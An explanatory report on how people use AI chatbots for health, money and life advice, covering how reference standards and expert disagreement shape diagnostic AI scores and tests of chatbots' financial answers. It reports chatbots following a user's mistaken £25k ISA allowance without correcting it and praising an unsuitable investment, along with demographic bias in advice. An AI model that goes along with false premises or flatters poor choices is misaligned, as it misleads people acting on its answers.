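# Ground truth, uncertainty and the limits of AI authority in health, finance and personal life

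## What people ask AI about their health, money and lives

People give AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a symptom, a blood test result, a week of sleep data, a pension balance or an account of a bad mood. Within seconds, the chatbot explains what it means and often suggests what to do about it. The answer may well be right, and it can read like the verdict of a doctor or a financial adviser. Whether it deserves that status depends on what evidence supports it, how anyone could check it, and who is responsible if it is wrong. Researchers who score AI answers compare them with a *reference standard*, often called the "ground truth", such as a laboratory test, what happened later or an expert's judgment. People seldom make this comparison for everyday questions about health and money, and some personal questions have no single right answer to compare with.

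### How many people ask, and what about

The largest figures come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a healthcare question each day. Of the roughly 800 million regular users at the time, one in four asked about healthcare in any given week, and over 5% of all messages were about healthcare. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations took place outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defined as 8am to 5pm. OpenAI produced these figures from its own message data, and the same document argues for changes to the rules on medical devices.

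Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* also found that people often ask ChatGPT about health. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, and a language model sorted 3.4 million of them by subject. Health and medicine was the most common of 28 subjects and the main topic of 10.2% of conversations. A broader count that includes emotional support gives 22%. Much of the difference from OpenAI's 5% is probably because OpenAI counted messages worldwide, while Rutgers counted whole conversations from American volunteers. The share of conversations about health was highest at around five and six in the morning, at about one in eight.

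In surveys, about a third of American adults say they use AI for health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI tools or chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Use is growing fast. In another KFF (2026) poll, published in June, 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

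Most of these people still see doctors. In the spring poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But Gallup found that 14% of recent users, an estimated 14 million adults, had skipped a visit to a provider within 30 days because of what the AI had told them. AP (2026) interviewed one regular user, Tiffany Davis of Mesquite, Texas, who takes weight-loss injections and consults ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. "I use it for anything that I'm experiencing," she said. People also use AI to ask about others' health. In October 2026, Americans sent ChatGPT over 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*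 (2026).

People ask AI fewer questions about money. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, reports that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, while only 9% use traditional advice. The 26% comes from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey that asked 5,026 people a milder question about how far such tools provide reliable financial information or advice. Twenty-five per cent chose "somewhat reliable" and 1% "completely reliable", so this trust is weak. Trust is also distinct from reliance, which means acting on an answer. Among people who had used AI when choosing a financial product, a clear majority compared its advice with other sources, and for most products fewer than a quarter followed its suggestion.

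Still, the same survey found 16% of consumers using AI for some personal finance task. Of these, 72% had it summarise or explain information, and 61% had it suggest what they should do.

People also ask AI questions that belong to no particular profession, such as whether to take a job offer, leave a relationship or move to a new city. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes an analysis of one million Claude conversations by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. About 6% of the conversations sought personal advice. Of those, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice has become the most common kind of request on ChatGPT, at 28.1%.

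### How a language model composes an answer

Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. It handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the user's question, any attached files and the answer so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A long answer takes many hundreds of these steps.

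Suppose the text so far ends "three bad nights in a row can be a sign of". The model will give a fair probability to words such as "stress", "insomnia" and "burnout". The probability of "burnout" describes how well the word continues the text, and it won't necessarily match the chance that the person asking is burnt out.

A model trained only to predict text would produce text of every kind, including rambling. Developers therefore train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which makes clear, helpful, well-organised replies more likely. Much of the familiar chatbot manner comes from this stage. Newer systems also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and can search the web or process a user's documents. These additions can greatly improve what goes into an answer, but the model still generates the answer token by token, in the manner that training has made likely.

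The style of a model's answer is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. A model can draw on many texts that agree about iron deficiency, but it may have only one line of a diary to explain why a particular person felt low on a particular Tuesday. Both answers will be grammatical, orderly and calm, because the model has thoroughly learned to write that way on any subject. A human adviser who doesn't know enough to answer often slows down, becomes vague or checks a reference book, and listeners notice. A model's text contains such signs, including words like "may" and "possibly", only where training has made them likely. Developers can train a model to hedge where it tends to be wrong, with varying success, but a reader can't tell from the hedge alone whether the training has worked.

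People tend to treat a machine's output as more objective and authoritative than equivalent output from a human, according to research from before chatbots were common, cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reviews earlier research in which models' over-confident tone did not always match their accuracy. In KFF's spring poll, 65% of those who used AI for health said a major or minor reason was that they felt the information was as reliable as what a healthcare provider would tell them.

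### Record, interpretation, diagnosis and decision

A single paragraph from a chatbot can contain four different things. A *record* is what a device measured or a person reported, before anyone interprets it. An *interpretation* is a proposed explanation of a record, and it may be wrong. A *diagnosis* is a judgment that a person has a condition, made under a professional standard by someone who is accountable for it. A *decision* is a choice about whether to act, and it depends on a person's values and on costs as well as on likelihoods.

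People already ask for all of these, often without distinguishing between them. In the Pew survey, 20% of adults used chatbots to help understand lab results, which is a request for interpretation, and 15% wanted help deciding whether to go to a doctor. A quarter wanted to find out what was causing their symptoms, which Kikuchi and colleagues describe as using chatbots "to diagnose symptoms". By the definition above, the chatbot's answer is an interpretation even if it names the correct disease, because no clinician has made the judgment or is responsible for it. Finance has no exact equivalent of a diagnosis, although a licensed adviser's personal recommendation is similar in that somebody is responsible for it.

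In an invented but ordinary case, an app collects sleep and step data from a phone and lets its user keep a short diary. After recording three nights of short sleep, a low step count and the note "felt flat", it displays "You are showing signs of burnout." Products with this kind of access are already on the market. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that users in the United States could connect their medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data, to the chatbot.

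| Words | What they are | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Three short nights | Record | The phone's sleep data |
| Low step count | Record | The phone's step counter |
| "Felt flat" | Record | The user's own report |
| "You are showing signs of" | Interpretation | The model, which proposes one cause for three separate entries |
| "Burnout" | A diagnosis in form only | The model; no professional has examined the user or answers for the judgment |
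| No words in the message | Decision | The user, who may infer a need to rest, cancel plans or ask for leave |

None of the records appears in the sentence on the screen. The user reads a conclusion about their condition and cannot see that it rests on two sensor readings and two words of diary. The verb does a lot of work here too. "Showing" presents the cause as something already visible, when a cold, a new baby or a heatwave could have left exactly the same entries. (Strictly speaking, even "short" and "low" go a little beyond the record, since each compares a number with some norm that the app has not displayed.)

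The message doesn't mention the decision, but the word "burnout" commonly implies a cause and a remedy. A person who accepts the word may well conclude that work is the problem and that they should take time off. That could be a good choice, but they could also lose a week's pay or a project they care about, and the app has no information about either.

The four also go wrong in different ways, so it is useful to keep them apart. If the phone spent the day on a desk, the step count is wrong and the user can correct it. Correcting a mistaken interpretation means considering other explanations, and perhaps collecting another week of diary entries. Keeping a diary cannot make "burnout" a diagnosis, which requires an assessment by someone qualified to make one. A decision can be a poor one for this person even when every fact behind it is correct.

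### Accuracy and standing

Current models are nonetheless strong at diagnosis when given a full case, with the history, examination findings and test results. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reported for NPR that large language models have matched or outperformed physicians on diagnostic reasoning tasks in some studies. By June 2026, the free default version of ChatGPT was performing about as well as OpenAI's most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*.

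The burnout message contains only three entries, not a full case. Even an experienced doctor could not diagnose anything from those entries alone and would start asking questions. A better model would write a better paragraph about them, but it would still lack the facts needed for a diagnosis.

Withholding answers also has drawbacks. About one in five of the AI health users in KFF's spring poll said a major reason for asking was that they could not afford to see a provider, and nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the advice from these tools is "substantially better than nothing". Someone with a worrying symptom at five in the morning may realistically have no other source of advice.

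So the open question is how far people should rely on an AI's answer, for which purposes, and what has to happen before they can rely on it more. Even an answer that warrants only limited reliance can do a great deal of good. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision, which the family put down to fatigue. The daughter entered the symptoms into ChatGPT and read that they could point to a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and possibly a stroke. Her mother took her blood pressure at once, the reading confirmed the concern, and she went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story, and one success doesn't show how often such replies mislead. The reply was an interpretation of the symptoms, not a diagnosis, but it was useful because it gave the family a reason to take a measurement and get her to people who could examine her.

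## What it takes to verify a diagnosis

In the case from Indonesia, the family could check part of the chatbot's answer within minutes using a blood pressure cuff, because its reading doesn't depend on what the chatbot wrote. Most diagnoses are harder to check. To score an AI system on a thousand cases, a researcher must first decide what counts as the correct answer in each one, and these choices can greatly change the score.

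The reference standard is whatever the researcher chooses. Olayinka notes in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) that reporting guidance now recommends this term over "ground truth" wherever the labels are uncertain.

### Kinds of reference standard

The table ranks the common kinds of standard roughly from strongest to weakest. A standard ranks higher if it gives direct evidence of the disease and depends less on one person's opinion.

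| Reference standard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue or laboratory confirmation | A biopsy that a pathologist examines under a microscope | The sample can miss the disease, and doctors usually take one only when they already suspect something |
| Follow-up over time | Whether a suspicious lump has grown a year later | It is slow, and treatment in the meantime changes the outcome |
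| Expert panel | Three radiologists who settle on one reading of a scan | All three may miss what the scan does not show |
| Single expert | One doctor's diagnosis in the patient's notes | Another doctor might have written something else |
| Self-report | A patient's statement that they once had asthma | The patient may have misunderstood or misremembered |

This order suits questions about disease. For questions about how much pain someone is in, or how low they feel, self-report ranks first because nobody has better evidence than that person.

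A standard also needs to be independent of the evidence the AI system uses. If experts label an X-ray by looking at it and an AI system then reads the same X-ray, the score measures how well the system matches the experts, and both can miss a disease that does not appear on the image. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that detect apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. Of these, 34 either used human readings of the same image as the standard or left the standard unclear. Dental X-rays miss much of the disease. In a study of human cadavers, where researchers could examine the tissue itself, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions and a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%.

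Researchers have tested one family of commercial dental products against both kinds of standard. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it found, was 92.3% when the standard was a consensus of people who had read the same images, and 47.9% when the standard was three-dimensional scans read blind. Differences in patients or product versions may explain part of the gap, but anyone who saw only the 92.3% would greatly overestimate how much disease the products find.

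The choice of standard doesn't always matter this much. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a meta-analysis, pooled eight studies that used a panel of at least two experts as the standard and seven that used other methods. Sensitivity was 92% with a panel and 90% with other methods, although the 90% could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. Most fractures show on an X-ray, which may be why the standard made so little difference.

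Even examining tissue can fail to settle a diagnosis, as in endometriosis, where tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Doctors long accepted that the best way to confirm the disease was to operate and examine the removed tissue under a microscope. Recent guidelines no longer single out surgery, largely because scans have improved, according to *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Scans detect deep lesions well but often miss superficial ones. Surgeons can overlook lesions under scar tissue, and pathologists have found the disease in tissue that looked normal during the operation. A sample may also be too small or too badly burnt to examine. Following patients over time is of limited help, since the severity of symptoms does not match the extent of the disease.

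Surgeons also operate mainly on people who probably have endometriosis. A system trained on surgical results therefore learns little about mild or unusual cases, where an early diagnosis might help most. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes how a system can score well by repeating doctors' mistakes if they have historically underdiagnosed a disease in some group of patients.

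### What "94% accurate" means

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) works through an example from bone marrow. When specialists suspect multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, they examine the marrow for plasma cells, a type of immune cell. A key criterion for the diagnosis is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. Plasma cells vary enormously in appearance, and experienced specialists can disagree about a borderline cell.

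To test a program that identifies these cells, researchers have experts label a set of images and then count how often the program gives the same label. If it matches on 94 of every 100 images, they report 94% accuracy. Gitau accepts that this figure is informative, but it measures how often the program agrees with those particular labels, not how often it is right about the patient. The same answers could score higher or lower against labels from other experts or labels that follow another hospital's conventions.

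Accuracy also doesn't show which answers were wrong. Plasma cells may make up only 1% to 15% of the cells in a sample. If they make up 6%, a program that labels every cell "not a plasma cell" is 94% accurate but never finds one. Small disagreements can also affect the diagnosis. In a count of 500 cells, 48 plasma cells are 9.6% of the total and 51 are 10.2%, so three disputed cells can move a patient across the 10% threshold.

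### How often doctors agree

The more often experts disagree, the more it matters which of them supplies the labels. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, measured agreement on 240 biopsies. Three leading specialists diagnosed each biopsy separately. When they disagreed, they reviewed the slide together at a multi-headed microscope until they reached a consensus, as *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes. The researchers then gave 115 practising pathologists 60 slides each, which produced 6,900 diagnoses to compare with the panel's.

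The pathologists agreed with the panel in 75.3% of readings overall. They agreed in 96% of readings for invasive cancer, but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. For atypia, they gave a milder diagnosis than the panel in 35% of readings and a more serious one in 17%, though these differences were not necessarily errors. Differences in either direction matter because women with atypia have a higher risk of later cancer and may need extra monitoring.

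The panel could also be wrong. Before any discussion, all three specialists agreed on 75% of the biopsies, and Elmore and colleagues had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' did. When pathologists reread the same biopsy after six months, they repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases, according to earlier research cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*.

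Disagreement may well be lower in ordinary practice than in the study by Elmore and colleagues, which included extra cases of the difficult kinds, supplied one slide per biopsy and allowed no second opinions.

A simple percentage can also make agreement look better than it is. If most patients are healthy, two doctors who say "well" to nearly everyone will usually agree, even if they pick out the ill at random. *Cohen's kappa* is a statistic that corrects for this:

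kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two doctors assess the same 100 patients:

| | Second doctor: ill | Second doctor: well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: ill | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First doctor: well | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

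The two doctors agree on 10 + 75 = 85 of the 100 patients, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept the same proportion of "ill" and "well". Both would say "ill" in 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of cases and "well" in 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, a total of 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29, or 0.48, which means the doctors achieved just under half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

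If each doctor had instead called half the patients ill, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Kappa therefore depends on how common a condition is as well as on the doctors' skill, so comparing kappas between very different groups of patients can mislead.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports how psychiatrists used a version of kappa to test the fifth edition of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, but only 0.28 for major depression, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 at individual adult sites. The researchers' scale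 rates 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable", while the 0.48 in the worked example would count as "good".

The figure is low partly because patients often have several problems at once. One clinician may diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, so they agree only on PTSD. People who meet the criteria for depression also differ widely from one another, and a patient may give different information in two interviews. Trials of the previous edition had used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, so Regier and colleagues expected less agreement in ordinary clinics.

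Doctors also disagree about what counts as a good chatbot answer. HealthBench is an OpenAI dataset for scoring chatbots' replies to health questions against written criteria on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Physicians who judged the same reply on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

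Most of the variance in the judgments, 81.8%, was specific to the case. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, so a few harsh graders or badly written criteria explain little of it. Some of the case-specific variance may be inconsistency, which Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure because no physician judged the same case twice.

Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians had separately tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The judges disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased something ambiguously, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, about the same as with no uncertainty. Perhaps doctors can readily agree that a question is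 open and that a good reply should admit it.

These tags explain only about 3% of the variance, and 94.1% of cases had just two judges, so the cause of most of the disagreement remains unknown. Still, when a user's message leaves out context, a chatbot could remove some of the disagreement about how to reply by asking for it.

### What a majority vote hides

When experts disagree, researchers often settle the label by majority vote. If three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart on an X-ray and two do not, the label becomes "enlarged heart", as if all five had seen one. A *soft label* records the split as 60% "enlarged" and 40% "not enlarged". A system trained on soft labels can learn which cases are borderline, and researchers can distinguish an answer that two experts would have supported from one that nobody would have. Gitau favours soft labels and argues that researchers should,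 at a minimum, publish an agreement statistic such as kappa with their data.

Majority votes can also make rankings of AI systems unstable. If a label depends on a single vote, leaving out one judge can reverse it, and such reversals can change which of two systems with similar scores ranks higher. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that estimates how strict or error-prone each judge is and then gives partial credit for disputed answers. The method produced steadier rankings in the paper's tests, but it assumes that every answer has a true level of quality behind the judges' labels.

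Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. Olayinka compared one AI system's labels for cell nuclei in breast tissue with those of five readers, who had labelled the same images both with and without suggestions from other software. For 19.62% of the pairs of reader and nucleus, the system agreed with the reader in one condition but not the other. These changes cancelled out, leaving overall agreement at about 55% in both conditions, as if the suggestions had made no difference.

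*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more radical argument that accuracy may fail to distinguish an expert from someone who labels cases at random. It treats each answer as a biased coin toss. If the "correct" answer is whatever most experts say, and any one expert agrees with it with probability *p*, that expert's expected accuracy is *p*. When nine in ten experts agree on every case, an expert can expect to score 90%, while a random labeller choosing between two answers can expect 50%. When experts split six to four, an expert can expect only 60%, and the chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 cases is about 16 in a million. As *p* falls towards 0.5, the expert's expected score approaches the random labeller's.

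Elangovan and colleagues checked the argument on 500 chest X-rays. They used the majority view of five radiologists as the standard and scored three other radiologists and several AI models against it. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy on X-rays where the five had all agreed, and 63% where the five had split three to two. When judging whether a medical device was present, the radiologists scored 98% on the unanimous X-rays and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 72%. On the split ones, they scored 67% and 60%, which narrowed the gap from 26 points to 7. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, but a stronger model couldn't score highly either against a standard that experts can't reproduce.

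An overall score can hide such a gap. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.66 on F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that were correct. On the X-rays with unanimous labels, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. That second comparison is uncertain because only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results and the number of cases separately for each level of expert agreement. They think soft labels do not remove the problem, since a single expert cannot reliably match a divided set of opinions either.

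The argument applies only when the standard is a majority opinion. If a biopsy or a later scan has settled each case, an expert who correctly disagreed with colleagues gets credit, and the test can again distinguish skill from guessing.

### Unconfirmed facts and conventions

Experts can disagree about a diagnosis even when it has a correct answer. In the dental review, two specialists independently read 1,717 X-rays and disagreed about 22% of the teeth. The tissue around each root was either inflamed or healthy, but the X-rays did not show it clearly enough for the specialists to agree. A better scan or a tissue sample could have shown who was right.

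Gitau instead argues that when two specialists in the bone marrow case disagree about whether a cell is a plasma cell, "neither is simply wrong", because each is applying a slightly different version of a standard that the profession has never fully written down. This goes too far as a general account of diagnosis, since further tests can sometimes identify an ambiguous cell and show that one of the specialists was wrong. Gitau's view fits the threshold for diagnosing myeloma better. The number of plasma cells in a patient's marrow is a fact, however hard it is to count them, but experts chose the convention that 10% is enough for myeloma and 9% is not, and they could revise it.

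Some diagnoses depend more on convention than others. Elmore and colleagues explain that breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and that pathologists impose the boundaries between categories. Two pathologists could agree about every cell on a slide and still disagree about whether it shows atypia, and a better microscope would not resolve their disagreement. Similarly, a person's low mood and lost sleep are real, but whether they count as major depression depends on which symptoms the diagnostic manual lists and how many it requires.

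One convention can still be better than another, and doctors can follow patients for years to find out which boundary best predicts who will develop cancer or benefit from treatment. Regier and colleagues draw a related distinction between reliability, which is whether clinicians agree, and validity, which is whether a category picks out people with the same underlying condition. Clinicians might agree perfectly about who has a fever even though those patients have quite different diseases, so high agreement does not prove that a category is valid. Low agreement is a more serious problem, because if clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, researchers can't expect those patients to share a cause or respond to the same treatment.

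Kappa alone cannot show whether a disagreement comes from missing evidence or from a loosely defined category. The 0.28 for depression probably reflects both. If a further examination would settle the disagreement, a chatbot can name it so that the user can arrange to have it. Otherwise, a better answer sets out the criteria and explains how close the person comes to meeting them. "You are showing signs of burnout" names no examination and gives no criteria. A blood test might show that the tired user is anaemic, but no test could establish how much exhaustion counts as burnout.

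## Money and personal questions without a single checkable answer

Financial questions, like medical ones, range from facts that anyone can check to judgments that no test could settle. Suppose a saver in the UK asks a chatbot about an ISA, an account with tax-free returns. The answer could contain a fact, a forecast and a judgment of *suitability*, or how well a choice fits a person's goals, debts and tolerance for loss.

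| Question | Kind | What would settle it | How an answer often fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can I pay into an ISA this year? | Fact | The current tax rules | It is out of date or applies to another country |
| Will shares grow faster than cash over the next five years? | Forecast | The next five years | It presents one possible future as certain |
| Should I put my ISA money into shares? | Suitability | No rule or later event; the answer depends on the saver's circumstances and priorities | It suits somebody else |

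### Why a good result does not prove a good decision

Suppose someone has put aside £10,000 for a tax bill due in a year. A savings account would turn it into £10,400. A certain share has a 60% chance of rising, which would make the money £14,000, and a 40% chance of falling, which would leave £6,000. On average the share does better:

0.6 × £14,000 + 0.4 × £6,000 = £10,800

But buying the share also brings a 40% chance of being unable to pay the bill. Even if the share rises and the buyer gains £4,000, the decision was a poor one, because they risked money they could not afford to lose for an average gain of £400 over the savings account. Someone with another £200,000 in savings and no bill to pay could reasonably buy the same share, and a fall in its price wouldn't make that decision a mistake.

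The result doesn't verify the forecast either, since a 60% chance allows for both a rise and a fall. If a chatbot gave a thousand people with tax bills a tip like this, each about a different share, roughly 600 would end the year pleased with its advice.

Schlosky and Raskie (2025) gave ChatGPT a more extreme case in *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*. A man trades options for his 90-year-old grandfather and makes $5 million in a year, using a strategy that can lose far more than it earns. The answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced, criticised the trades as unsuitable despite the profit.

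### Facts and sums

In 2026, the UK consumer organisation Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common questions about personal finance. Its experts marked each answer out of 20 on accuracy and on four other criteria. Gemini scored highest for accuracy with 67%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest with 58%. These percentages are shares of the available marks, not of answers that were correct.

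The tools did best where good answers were easy to find online, such as how to pay off debt or what the state pension is worth. They often failed on details that had changed. ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, and two other tools gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Some answers were also wrong for the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini said travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for medical conditions, a figure ChatGPT took from American websites. UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who relied on the answer could fail to declare a condition.

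Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. OpenAI said its own tests with web search switched on gave different results. People cannot yet claim compensation from AI firms for inaccurate advice, though the Mills Review considered the possibility.

Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes an earlier test by the same organisation, in September 2025, in which researchers asked six tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. One question contained a deliberate mistake: it asked how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance" when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and suggested ways to invest the full £25,000, which could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. ChatGPT's default model was then GPT-5, so this result is dated. In the 2026 test, Copilot pointed out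 an upcoming cut to the ISA allowance, so an answer that was correct in 2025 may soon be wrong.

Calculations are also easy to check, and here newer models have clearly improved. Schlosky and Raskie posed a retirement problem in which a couple save $60,000 a year for 30 years at a 7% return. They then want to withdraw the same amount every year for 20 years, with a 4% return on what remains, and leave $500,000 to their heirs. The solution has three steps:

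1. Savings at retirement: $60,000 × (1.07³⁰ − 1) / 0.07 = $5,667,647.
2. Amount to reserve at retirement so that it grows to $500,000 in 20 years: $500,000 / 1.04²⁰ = $228,193.
3. Yearly withdrawal that uses up the remaining $5,439,454 over 20 years at 4%: about $400,245.

GPT-4o answered $171,727 to a plain prompt. When a longer prompt told it to act as a highly competent adviser, it answered $380,267 because it subtracted the whole $500,000 at retirement instead of the smaller sum that would grow into it. GPT-5 came within $21 of the correct answer with both prompts.

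The exact answer still depends on a forecast. If the couple's savings earned 5% before retirement instead of 7%, they could withdraw only about $277,000 a year. That difference is about six times as large as GPT-4o's error with the longer prompt. The plan also depends on whether leaving a $500,000 inheritance is worth living on less, which only the couple can decide.

### Advice that fits the person

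Schlosky and Raskie found that GPT-5's arithmetic was much more accurate than GPT-4o's, but its recommendations were largely the same. They gave GPT-4o 21 invented cases and repeated seven of them with GPT-5. Raskie is a practising financial planner, and the two judged the answers from their own expertise.

In one case, a couple find $500,000 in cash and jewellery in the walls of their new house, keep $50,000 for emergencies and invest the rest. GPT-4o assumed that the find was theirs. GPT-5 improved on this by telling them to check who legally owned it. With the longer prompt, it also advised them to set aside 35–40% for tax, yet called them "smart" for putting $450,000 into index funds. Each piece of advice is plausible alone, but investing that much leaves only $50,000, far less than GPT-5 told them to set aside. Schlosky and Raskie did not give the same cases to human advisers, so the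 test cannot show whether people would have done better.

Another way to test suitability is to change one fact about a person and see whether the recommendation changes when it should. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a study that gave seven chatbots three scenarios about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and how to invest $300,000. The researchers changed only the race and gender of the person in each scenario. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone, while the lowest figure from any chatbot was $19,500, according to Quartz (2026). DeepSeek advised a household headed by an African American man to hold 75% of its portfolio in bonds, compared with 30% for households headed by a white man or a white woman.

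The university reports that all seven chatbots recommended that everyone withdraw 4% of their savings a year in retirement, but Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some people. The researchers used free versions in August 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) reports a larger test of newer models: GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose a cautious, balanced or aggressive portfolio for 1,000 invented investors. The researchers asked about each investor five times because a model's answers can vary. All three based their choices mainly on financial facts, especially how much risk the investor would accept and how long they planned to invest. Ethnicity had no detectable effect on GPT or Claude and a small one on Gemini, which recommended slightly more caution for non-white investors. Only Claude's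 choices varied with gender. These findings are much more reassuring than the Georgia results, but the models still differed substantially in how much risk they recommended for the same investors.

The prompts in that test listed nine facts about each investor in a standard form. Real people seldom do this. In a typical question given by MIT Sloan, someone asks where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards, without mentioning any debts, a goal or when they will need the money. Even when people supply such facts, models may not use them properly. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed the same investment problem to leading models across 21 countries, each in its own language. The explanations referred to local conditions, but the recommendations were nearly uniform, and the models failed to account for a household's assets and debts even when the prompt stated them.

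In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by asking instead whether people would be better off following a chatbot's advice than doing what they do now. They had 1,000 American adults write the prompts they would use, then simulated people from the age of 22 with realistic pay, job losses and market returns. For each year of a simulated life, they took a prompt from someone of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's finances, and sent it to GPT-5.2. The simulated person then followed the advice. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

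The reference standard was *life cycle theory*, an economic account of how people should spread spending and risk over their lives. By this standard, the advice would improve on most people's current behaviour. Nearly all the simulated people over 30 built up substantial savings, and more than 99% invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that about 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 saved. De Silva, a finance professor at Stanford, told Blumberg that the advice was "better than the way many people make decisions", such as asking friends and family.

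The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. People who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings, and retired people spent too little. A detailed prompt written by the researchers reduced these problems. Women's prompts led to nearly $60,000 less wealth at retirement than men's. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues added random gender labels to prompts that had none. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from differences in what men and women asked, and one-third from the model answering the same question differently depending on gender. The researchers could not tell whether that third reflects bias or reasonable assumptions, such as that women live longer.

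These results and the poor marks from Which? can both be right. "Save more, diversify and take less risk as you age" is sound advice for most people, and a chatbot can give it and still get a tax rate wrong. But the simulation assumes that people follow every recommendation, and real people may not. It also tests whether the advice fits an economic theory of a good life plan, so a person who sensibly spends more now to care for a dying parent would score badly.

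### Who knows what a person feels

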